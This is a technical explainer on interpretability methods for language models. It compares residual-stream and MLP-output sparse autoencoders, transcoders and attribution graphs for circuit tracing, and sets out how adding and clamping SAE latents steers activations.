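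The approximation is poor when m is not linear in a. Suppose m stays constant until a latent's activation passes 1, then rises by 0.5 per unit. Moving the latent from 0 to 3 raises m by 1.0, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at ten points between 0 and 3. Seven of those points are above 1, so the average gradient is 0.35 and the estimate is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05.

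Marks and colleagues found that simple gradients were accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which were much more accurate there. A study that relies on simple gradients could miss early residual-stream latents in particular.

The weight of an edge from node u to a later node d is

    edge(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u_patch − u_clean)

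where ∂d/∂u treats every node between u and d as constant. This matters most for edges between residual-stream latents. The stream after block 7 affects the stream after block 8 directly, because the model carries it forward, and also through block 8's attention and MLP. The indirect routes already have nodes and edges of their own, so the direct edge should not count them again.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

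To test a circuit C, one sets every node outside it to its average value and measures m again. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

    faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node is set to its average value. On held-out sentences, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B to explain half of the performance.

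The comparison with neurons somewhat favors SAEs. It counts every coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including those in the residual stream, where there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a single property. MLP neurons alone might have done better. The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences use different words.

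In the reverse test, the team ablated only a few of the circuit's nodes from the full model. This wiped out the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. With neurons, it took hundreds of nodes in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The latents therefore carry information about grammatical number that the error terms can't replace.

In a second application, Marks and colleagues used the nodes to reduce gender bias in classifiers. They trained the classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers learned to rely on gender. They then found each classifier's circuit and ablated the latents that looked irrelevant to profession, 55 of 67 in Pythia-70M. On balanced data, the Pythia classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell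 from 87.4% to 54.0%. In Gemma 2 2B, the ablation removed the gender bias but also did some damage, which they repaired by retraining the final classifier on the same biased data.

### Many SAEs at once

Without the error terms, step 2 would splice 78 SAEs into Gemma 2 2B at once. Several SAEs do more damage than one, partly because their errors add up and partly because earlier SAEs give later ones distorted inputs that may be unlike anything in their training data.

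*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the model's loss was 3.55 with three SAEs in place and 7.83 with seven, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability fell from about 3% to 0.04%. Training small updates to the model's weights with all the SAEs in place cut the losses to 2.45 and 2.78. This makes the spliced model usable, but any circuit found in it belongs to the adapted model, which may compute things slightly differently from the original.

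These figures aren't broken down by site, and I found no direct measurement that is. Marks and colleagues list the loss for each of their Pythia-70M SAEs, spliced in one at a time, which allows a rough estimate for each site.

| Site | Delta loss of one SAE | Sum over six layers | Sum of L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 915 |
| MLP output | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.68 | 524 |
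| Residual stream | 0.24 to 0.58 | 2.85 | 422 |

If the losses added up, the total loss from splicing in all six residual-stream SAEs would be about four times that from splicing in all six MLP-output SAEs. Real losses could be higher because earlier SAEs distort the inputs to later ones. For the residual stream they could also be lower, because each SAE rewrites the whole stream and may discard part of an earlier error. I am more confident that the residual-stream total is larger than that it is four times as large.

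The table is also roughly consistent with the earlier calculation for a 26-layer stack. Replacing every attention and MLP output would increase the loss by about 0.84 and use 1,440 active latents per token, while using one residual-stream SAE at the last layer would increase it by 0.55 and use 72.

### Error terms as nodes

Keeping ε in the graph avoids the problem, because every SAE then passes its input through unchanged. But each error term is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and it counts as a single node. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested their circuits with error terms removed. Removing the attention and MLP error terms did limited damage, but removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model and capped how well a circuit could perform, however many latents it had. *RelP* (2025), which estimates effects differently, found the same pattern on the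 same task.

This is consistent with the sums in the table. A residual-stream SAE replaces the whole stream, so anything it fails to reconstruct is lost unless the error term is included.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research training programme, argues that error nodes also make bad SAEs score better. The less an SAE reconstructs, the more information its error term carries, and the fewer latents the circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. In the extreme case, an SAE that reconstructs nothing gives a perfectly faithful circuit with one node per site.

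Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in their circuits when the SAEs were qualitatively better. Comparisons of circuits should therefore report this share alongside the number of nodes, especially when the circuits use different sites.

### One feature in two graphs

Suppose the MLP at layer 3 writes the feature "the subject is plural", the MLP at layer 8 reads it, and nothing in between changes it. A graph of attention-output and MLP-output latents represents this as one node at layer 3 with a direct edge to a node at layer 8. A residual-only graph has a node for the feature after each of layers 3 through 7, and another after layer 8 if the feature is still in the stream. Most of the edges in this chain of up to six nodes show only that the feature stayed in the stream.

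The nodes in the chain may have different labels if latents last for only one layer, as they often did in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*.

A residual-only graph doesn't show which component carries an effect from one layer to the next. Suppose a latent in the stream after block 7 has a total effect of 1.0 through a latent after block 8, with 0.6 coming from the stream carrying the direction forward, 0.3 going through the MLP and 0.1 through attention. The full method gives a direct edge of 0.6 and separate paths through the MLP and attention. A residual-only graph gives a single edge of 1.0, and would give the same edge if the whole effect went through the MLP.

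An MLP-output graph has trouble with cross-layer superposition, which seems to affect grammatical number. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces agreement in a larger Pythia model using neurons and attention heads instead of SAEs. It found that number was represented along a single direction in the activations, but this direction appeared to change from layer to layer as MLPs wrote more information about number.

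If six MLPs each contribute an effect of 0.05 to such a feature, a node threshold of 0.1 would remove all six MLP-output latents from the graph but keep a residual-stream latent for the finished feature, which would have an effect of 0.3. Marks and colleagues used this threshold for the Pythia circuit in their case study. A lower threshold would bring the six latents back, but as six unrelated nodes.

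Marks and colleagues include all the sites rather than choosing one, which makes the graph larger. They don't count nodes by site, but they list the sites behind each group of nodes in their circuits for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". Residual-stream latents appear in every group in both models, which may partly reflect the repetition from layer to layer. The latents that detect the subject's number come from both the residual stream and MLP outputs, and in Pythia also from the embeddings. Attention outputs contribute in the later stages, as expected, because attention has to move the number from the subject to the verb.

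One group of latents in Gemma 2 2B comes entirely from the residual stream, at about layers 11 to 18. These latents track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural and stay active until the phrase ends. An MLP-output SAE would probably miss much of this, since MLPs don't have to rewrite information that is already in the residual stream.

### Four residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2 9B

Lieberum and colleagues listed extending this method to larger models among the open problems for Gemma Scope. The method uses three SAEs per layer, which comes to 126 for Gemma 2 9B and 240 for an 80-layer model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses only four, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart, with no error terms. The argument is that later layers get information only through the stream, so the latents that matter at one point are all that the rest of the model needs.

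The project also replaced the threshold in step 4, because scoring latents one by one can keep a latent and drop another that it depends on. It trained a mask that selects latents jointly, so that the circuit uses few latents but favors the right answer over the wrong one as strongly as the full model does. Each latent that the mask switches off takes its average value at that token position.

One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. On the task of predicting what Python prints when a program looks up a dictionary key, the mask did much better than integrated gradients, which never recovered more than half of the performance. The two methods were closer on subject–verb agreement.

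The circuit for the Python task also led to a correct prediction. It relied on latents that respond to repeated tokens, which suggested that the model checks whether the key has appeared before but not whether it appeared as a key. The team therefore wrote a dictionary in which the name "Ethan" was a value and looked it up as a key. The correct continuation is an error message, but the model assigned that a probability of 8% and the digit "1" a probability of 66%. Though only one example, this is better evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score, because the circuit led the team to a mistake that nobody had seen yet.

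The approach did worse on a task where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each possible name needs a latent in all four SAEs, even if the middle layers do nothing with it, so the circuits were large. These latents form a chain like the one in the layer 3 example, with four latents per name.

The number of latents is small partly because few SAEs were used. The 500 nodes in Gemma 2 2B average about six for each of the 78 SAEs, and the 20 latents average five for each of four SAEs. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and faithfulness levels all differ, but it doesn't suggest that residual-stream circuits are much sparser at any one point in the model.

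A commenter on the report accepted using only residual-stream SAEs but thought that skipping layers was unprincipled. The commenter argued that a single SAE at the last layer could reproduce the model's behaviour, up to reconstruction error, while showing almost nothing about how the model arrived at it. The team agreed that its circuits may miss how and when the model computes something, but replied that it is still useful to know which representations matter at a few bottlenecks and how they change between them.

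I think the reply is right, and the Python example supports it, but the reply doesn't answer the more awkward part of the objection. Removing SAEs tends to improve both faithfulness and node count, so we can't use these measures to decide how many layers it is safe to skip. To find out, one would have to compare circuits with different spacings on a task whose intermediate steps are known. The team acknowledged that it had not yet compared its four SAEs with a denser set. It also confirmed that the method finds only nodes, and that the arrows in its diagrams show only which way attention can move information.

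The report proposes a compromise called Layer Output Buffer SAEs. If a is the residual stream at layer 10 and b is the stream at layer 20, one would train an SAE on b − a, the total update from ten layers. A name that passes through unchanged contributes nothing to b − a, so it needs no latent there. If layers 12 and 15 each write part of a feature, the whole feature appears in b − a. An MLP output is the same kind of difference taken over a single sublayer, so the proposal lies between residual-stream and MLP-output SAEs and would reduce the main problem with each. It still wouldn't show which of the ten layers wrote a feature, and the report has no results for it.

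### Choices in later studies

The right choice depends on whether one wants to know what information the model uses or which component produces it. Kharlapenko et al. (2025) needed to know about components in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, which studies how Gemma 1 2B picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They found latents that detect when the model has performed a task and others that carry the task out, and claimed that the detecting latents affect the others through the attention and MLP sublayers. A residual-only graph could have contained both kinds of latent, but it could not have shown the sublayers connecting them.

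Training compute also matters for anyone without a ready-made suite of SAEs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out that the overlap between neighbouring residual-stream SAEs wastes compute. SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn separate sets of features. This favours MLP outputs for full coverage, and widely spaced SAEs if one uses the residual stream.

However, MLP-output SAEs have their own weakness in circuit tracing. Their latents describe an MLP's output, but an edge into a latent still passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the edge's weight depends on the particular text. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, used transcoders instead of MLP-output SAEs for this reason, after finding that the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output at least about as well at the same L0.

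## Transcoders as an alternative to MLP-output autoencoders

An MLP-output SAE shows what a layer wrote on a given token, but not how the layer computed it from its input, because the SAE's encoder reads only the output.

### The edge into an MLP-output latent

Take an earlier latent u with activation f_u and decoder direction d_u, and a latent v in an SAE on a later MLP's output, with encoder direction e_v. Let x be that MLP's input. A small rise in f_u moves x along d_u, the MLP turns this into a change in its output m, and the encoder of v picks up the part of the change that lies along e_v. The edge weight that gradient methods such as sparse feature circuits estimate is therefore

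    edge(u → v) = f_u · (e_vᵀ J(x) d_u)
    J(x) = W_out D(x) W_in

J(x) is the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. D(x) is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the neurons' nonlinearities at x. For ReLU neurons, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. W_in and W_out are the same for every input, but D(x) changes whenever a different set of neurons is on.

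A toy MLP with two neurons shows how much this can matter:

    h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
    h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)
    score of v = 2h₁ − h₂

Suppose u writes along the first coordinate and has an activation of 1 on three different inputs.

| Input x | Neurons that are on | Edge from u to v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | h₁ | +2 |
| (1, 1.5) | none | 0 |
| (1, 3) | h₂ | −1 |

The same upstream latent, equally active each time, raises the score of v, leaves it alone or lowers it.

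*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical experiment on one prompt, which shows that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate a later latent. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent is sometimes active without the later one. Averaging the effect over many prompts gives a general figure, but hides how important the effect is on any particular prompt.

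### Replacing the MLP

A transcoder avoids the Jacobian by standing in for the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

    z(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
    TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The two training losses differ only in what the network reads:

    MLP-output SAE:  ‖m − SAE(m)‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on the latents)
    transcoder:      ‖m − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on the latents)

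A transcoder latent therefore has an encoder direction that reads the residual stream, as in a residual-stream SAE, and a decoder direction that writes an update to it, as in an MLP-output SAE. Since the encoder of v now reads x directly, nothing stands between it and the direction that u wrote:

    MLP-output SAE:  edge(u → v) = f_u · (e_vᵀ J(x) d_u)
    transcoder:      edge(u → v) = f_u · (e_vᵀ d_u)

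The transcoder's edge is the activation of u multiplied by a dot product of two weight vectors. Only the activation depends on the text, so one can compute the dot product for every pair of latents without running the model.

In the toy example, a transcoder could have one latent with encoder direction (1, −1) and another with direction (1, 1) and a bias of −3. Latent u adds 1 to the scores of both latents on all three inputs in the table. The text affects only which latents exceed their thresholds.

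The dot product is the whole edge only if some other parts of the model stay fixed. Before the stream reaches the encoder, a normalisation step divides it by its own size, which depends on every latent that has written to it. Computing the edge this way therefore requires freezing the denominator at its value on the text in question. The denominator is the same for every upstream latent at that token, so it rescales the edges into v without changing their signs or order.

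If u is at an earlier token, its effect reaches v through attention heads, and one has to freeze the attention patterns as well. A head is then a linear map, and the edge through it is

    f_u · A · (e_vᵀ W_OV d_u)

where A is the head's attention weight between the two tokens and W_OV is a fixed matrix that takes what the head reads to what it writes. MLPs in between also count as fixed, because their transcoder latents are separate nodes with edges of their own. Even then, the edge is a contribution to the score of v, and whether v becomes active still depends on its threshold.

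Replacing d_u with each token's embedding also gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on a latent. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

### Results on GPT-2 small and Pythia

The easier edges would be of little use if transcoders approximated the MLP poorly. Splicing in a transcoder or an MLP-output SAE adds error to the residual stream at the same point, so their delta losses are directly comparable. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty for both. They varied the penalty and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or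 better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models.

The differences were small in absolute terms, because even replacing the MLP's output with its mean raised the loss by at most about 0.1. The team also tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, and acknowledged that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" reports a blind interpretability comparison of 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on Pythia-410M. Clear patterns appeared in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's, which is no real difference. The SAE was trained on the MLP's input, so the result is only weak evidence about MLP-output SAEs.

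The more interesting difference is that 16 of the SAE's interpretable latents seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's. Both dictionaries read the same vector, but the SAE has to reconstruct all of it, including the token's identity, while the transcoder only has to keep what helps predict the MLP's output. This fits the suspicion, raised earlier about random transformers, that some of the residual stream's good interpretability scores come from simple token latents.

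The team then tested whether the weights were informative by trying to work out what latents do without reading text that activates them. For one latent at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they traced the edges on a prompt they couldn't see and took the de-embeddings of the layer 0 latents they found. These pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

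Dunefsky and colleagues also revisited a known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had traced much of this behavior to the MLP at layer 10. When they kept only the most relevant latents or neurons of that MLP, a handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do as well. The transcoder never recovered all of it, though, and performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised the probability of every year about equally.

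### The reversal on Gemma 2 2B

Lieberum and colleagues trained one suite of transcoders for Gemma Scope, on the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B, and found the opposite. At the same L0, transcoders raised the model's loss more than MLP-output SAEs did. They offer four possible explanations:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer architectures. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, for example, and GPT-2 small does not.
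- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in their transcoders or in the SAEs of the earlier study.
- Other training details may have helped SAEs more. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no method for reviving or preventing dead latents, unlike most SAE work of the time.

The Gemma result is expected on general grounds. An SAE encoder receives the MLP output m and only has to compress it, while a transcoder has to compute m from the MLP input x with a single layer of thresholded units. Gating makes this harder because each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the input, which a thresholded linear unit can't do exactly.

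But gating and model size can't be the whole explanation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* compares the two methods on Pythia-160M, a small model with ordinary MLPs, using TopK encoders for both. With 32 active latents, plain transcoders raised the loss by 1.23% and MLP-output SAEs raised it by 1.10%. With 64, the figures were 1.46% and 0.79%. The transcoders also explained 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points less of the variance at each of the five later layers tested.

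This also makes JumpReLU unnecessary as an explanation. The most likely explanation is that the SAEs in the 2024 comparison were weaker than they could have been, because of either the learning rate or the many dead latents. The Pythia figures are also odd, though, since a transcoder with more active latents should not do more damage than one with fewer. Noise or a training problem may have inflated the gap at 64.

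The scaling used in the Gemma training could also have contributed. For the transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues replaced their usual scaling with one that divides both input and target by the typical size of the input, which is √2304 = 48 in Gemma 2 2B, so the target's length was not necessarily near 1. The smoothing window they set for the JumpReLU thresholds may then have suited the transcoders less well, and comparing at equal L0 wouldn't correct for that.

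### Skip transcoders

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a sparse dictionary represents a dense linear map badly. A skip transcoder adds a second route from input to output, which handles that part without any latents:

    TC_skip(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The loss is again the squared error against m. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* introduced the design and compared it with MLP-output SAEs on four models, after training each network on 8 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations of about 500 latents, using 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages for each. The table gives results for SAEs, plain transcoders (where the study trained them) and skip transcoders, in that order. Scores are percentages, and k is the number of active latents.

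| Model | Width, k | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 33K, 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10% / 1.23% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 33K, 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79% / 1.46% / 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 66K, 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49% / – / 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131K, 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50% / – / 1.00% |
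| Gemma 2 2B | 131K, 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60% / – / 0.53% |

Skip transcoders have the best scores and the lowest loss in every row. Plain transcoders get most of the interpretability gain but not the improvement in loss, so reading the MLP's input seems to improve interpretability, while the skip connection seems to lower the loss. Even the smallest gap in fuzzing scores, 4 points on Gemma 2 2B, is larger than the 2-point gap between residual-stream and MLP-output SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B.

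The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table because the Gemma SAEs were poor. At the four layers with published figures, they explained only 17% to 22% of the variance of the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. It is hard to say how a well-trained SAE would have done.

The skip connection also adds nothing to L0, although in Gemma 2 2B W_skip has 2,304 × 2,304, or about 5.3 million, weights and acts on every token. The interpretability scores cover only the latents, so nobody has explained the part of the output that passes through the skip. An SAE can't use a comparable skip connection, because the connection could simply copy m. A useful control would be to fit the linear map alone and measure how much of the variance it explains without any latents, but the study leaves this kind of analysis to future work.

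The skip connection does at least keep the edges independent of the text. If two layers with skip matrices S₁ and S₂ lie between u and v, and one ignores attention and normalisation, the edge is

    f_u · e_vᵀ (I + S₂)(I + S₁) d_u

The product expands into four paths, one straight along the stream, one through each skip, and one through both. With ten layers in between there are 1,024 paths, so the single number, though easy to compute, gives little information about which layers carried the effect.

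For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Adding the skip connection lowered the FVU at a given L0. They justify the connection by the near-linear behaviour of MLPs and by cross-layer superposition, since a linear map can transform a feature that an earlier layer began without using latents on it. They don't compare the transcoders with the suite's MLP-output SAEs, so their results don't show whether the reversal on Gemma 2 2B would hold for skip transcoders trained with the same care as the SAEs.

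### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced attribution graphs, Anthropic's method for showing how a model arrives at a particular token. The graphs are based on a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read the stream at one layer and write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. With SAEs on either the residual stream or the MLP outputs, the MLP's nonlinearity would still lie between latents in different layers. Transcoders remove it, so the edges into a latent add up to its score when the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are frozen. Writing to many layers also shortens the paths through the graph. When several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, single-layer transcoders need a latent for each, which creates a long chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder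 replaced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents with latents in layer 1. With 10 million latents in each case, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

A graph has nodes for the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The error terms are essential. Without them, when the largest cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP in Anthropic's 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stays the same on only about half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. The method therefore adds the errors back for each prompt, as sparse feature circuits do. It then prunes the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

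Because error terms have no incoming edges, a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. It was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for single-layer ones. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly latents, was nearly the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. So the single-layer transcoders explained most individual steps about as well, but their paths were longer and therefore more likely to reach an error term.

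McDougall and colleagues built the same kind of graph for Gemma 3 1B, on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for any given share of the influence on the output, and skip connections reduced the number for both kinds. They describe the pattern as general but plot it for only this prompt. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

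The shorter paths in a cross-layer graph can leave out steps the model took. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the model works this way, their graph is unfaithful to it. The sparsity penalty favors combining steps, because one latent that writes the results of two steps incurs a smaller penalty than a separate latent for each. A researcher who wants to know how many steps the model took should therefore check the cross-layer graph against a single-layer one.

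They also tested the graphs by changing latents and comparing the effects with the predictions. Influence between pairs of latents in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier latent. The same changes had similar effects one layer later in the original model and its transcoder version, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

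When attention is frozen, the graph leaves out the mechanism behind some behaviours. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the probability of "Sally" now. Circuits made of MLP-output SAE latents would have a similar gap if attention were frozen. Sparse feature circuits avoid it by letting gradients flow through the attention patterns, but as a result their edges hold only for the texts measured.

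### When to keep the MLP-output autoencoder

A transcoder's main advantage is its edges, which aren't needed if the goal is only to know what a layer wrote. An MLP-output SAE encodes the vector the MLP actually produced, while a transcoder's latents describe its own prediction of that vector. On text unlike the training data, a transcoder may have a plausible set of active latents while the MLP outputs something else. An SAE can also reconstruct such an output badly, but a transcoder has an additional source of error because it must compute the output as well as describe it.

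The SAE is also better than a skip transcoder for getting a complete list of what a layer writes. Anything the MLP computes linearly can pass through W_skip without appearing among the transcoder's latents, but an SAE has to represent it with latents or leave it in the error. The same limitation applies to the "residual stream transcoder" that *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* suggests making by adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's W_skip. This transcoder predicts the stream after the MLP, but everything already in the stream passes through without a latent, so it can't replace a residual-stream SAE for finding features.

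The evidence on which method better detects a known property varies by model. In the study's sparse-probing tests on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs scored higher than skip transcoders at layers 10 (71.5 vs. 70.6), 14 (80.0 vs. 76.0) and 18 (78.9 vs. 75.2), even though the SAEs explained little variance. On Pythia-160M, skip transcoders did better at every layer tested except the first.

In practice, the choice may depend on availability. Gemma Scope has both transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but only the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. On the 2B model, Lieberum and colleagues found that the SAEs disturb the model less than the transcoders at the same L0. A researcher tracing circuits in that model might still accept the transcoders' higher loss to get edges that don't change with the text, but the SAEs are better for splicing a reconstruction into the model or listing what an MLP adds.

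## Steering from each site

Steering means changing what a model writes by editing its activations while it runs. SAEs are attractive for this because each latent has a direction and, usually, a label. Someone who wants a model to talk about weddings can look for a latent labelled "weddings" and add its decoder direction to the activations.

### Adding and clamping

Let x be the activation at the chosen site, d the latent's decoder direction (with length one) and f the latent's activation on the current token. The simplest intervention adds a fixed multiple of d at every token:

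    x′ = x + s · d

The strength s is usually a steering factor times the latent's largest activation on ordinary text, because some latents reach much higher activations than others.

Clamping sets the latent's activation to a chosen value c and leaves the other latents alone. Since x is the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus the error term ε, keeping the error term gives

    x′ = x̂ + (c − f) · d + ε = x + (c − f) · d

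Clamping is also an addition, but the amount added depends on the token. With a clamp value of c = 20, it adds 20 where the latent is off and 16.8 where the latent is already at 3.2. With c = 0, it removes the latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping.

Some studies drop the error term. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise one latent's activation, decode, and put the result in place of the original activation, which gives

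    x′ = x̂ + s · d = x + s · d − ε

Every token then gets the steering vector and the SAE's whole reconstruction error. On the residual stream, this error can raise the model's loss noticeably. Splicing in one SAE that Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind trained on GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06 before any steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the decoder direction directly to the activation and using the SAE only as a source of directions.

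### Adding the same vector at either site

Suppose one adds s · d to the MLP output. The block then sums

    r_before + a + (m + s · d) = r_after + s · d

Adding s · d to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just after the block. Every later layer receives the same input, so the model's predictions are the same. When steering by addition, the two sites therefore differ only in which directions their dictionaries contain.

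Normalisation is one limit on this equivalence. If the vector is added to Gemma 2's raw MLP output, before the RMSNorm that follows the MLP, the norm rescales the sum to its usual size. A very large s would then mostly displace the MLP's own output. Gemma Scope's MLP-output SAEs are trained on activations taken after this norm, so their directions can be added to the stream unchanged.

A comparison of steering at the two sites also has to match their positions in the stream. Some residual-stream SAEs, including the one Conmy and Nanda used, read the stream as it enters a block. A vector added there passes through that block's attention and MLP, whose outputs may change as a result, so the matching MLP output is the previous block's.

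The same steering factor can also make the two sites seem to behave differently only because their units differ. If the two latents' maximum activations were 3.2 and 1.0, as in the first section's small example, a factor of 10 would add 32 units at one site and 10 at the other.

A common complaint about steering in the residual stream is that an edit there can affect many later computations at once, which limits how specific it is. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes this problem, but also calls the residual stream the most common site for steering, because it is accessible throughout the forward pass and carries information between all the layers. Adding the vector to an MLP output wouldn't avoid the problem, since the vector ends up in the same stream. *MetaSteer* edits the attention projections instead.

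Cross-layer superposition gives some reason to expect better steering directions from the residual-stream dictionary, though this still needs to be tested empirically. In the earlier example, one layer wrote (1, 0.5) for a feature whose full direction was (1, 0), and another layer cancelled the second coordinate. An MLP-output latent for the first layer's part would have the unit direction (0.89, 0.45). Adding 10 units of it gives 8.9 units of the feature and 4.5 units of interference, and there is no reason to expect another layer to cancel this extra interference. A latent trained on the residual stream after both layers could have the direction (1, 0), without the interference.

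### Clamping a total or a contribution

The effect of clamping a latent depends on its activation f, which measures a concept's total strength in the residual stream at one site and only the MLP's contribution at the other. Suppose a concept has strength 10 in the stream after a block, of which this block's MLP wrote 3 and earlier layers wrote 7. Setting the MLP-output latent to zero subtracts 3 and leaves 7, while setting the residual-stream latent to zero subtracts 10 and can remove the concept entirely.

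The table gives the concept's strength in the stream after each intervention, on three tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by earlier layers | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Written by this MLP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No intervention | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MLP-output latent set to 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Residual-stream latent set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP-output latent set to 5 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Residual-stream latent set to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

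Clamping the residual-stream latent fixes the concept's total, whatever the earlier layers did, while clamping the MLP-output latent fixes only one contribution, so the total still varies from token to token. The MLP-output clamp removes the concept completely only on token C, where this MLP was the only source.

If the MLP had been suppressing the concept, the clamp could strengthen it. For example, if the MLP wrote −3 to a stream holding 7, the stream would then hold 4. The MLP-output SAE would have an opposite-pointing latent active at 3, and setting that latent to zero would raise the concept from 4 back to 7.

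The arithmetic assumes that both dictionaries contain the same direction d, that each latent's activation equals the amount of d present, and that no other active latent overlaps with it. Real SAEs meet these conditions only roughly.

- If the encoder reads 8 when the stream contains 10, zeroing the latent leaves 2.
- If the strength falls below a JumpReLU latent's threshold, the latent is off, and setting it to zero changes nothing.
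- If the SAE has split the concept among several latents, zeroing one of them leaves the others. The latent for Arabic script that missed some instances of "al-" is an example.
- Part of the concept may be in the error term, which clamping deliberately keeps.

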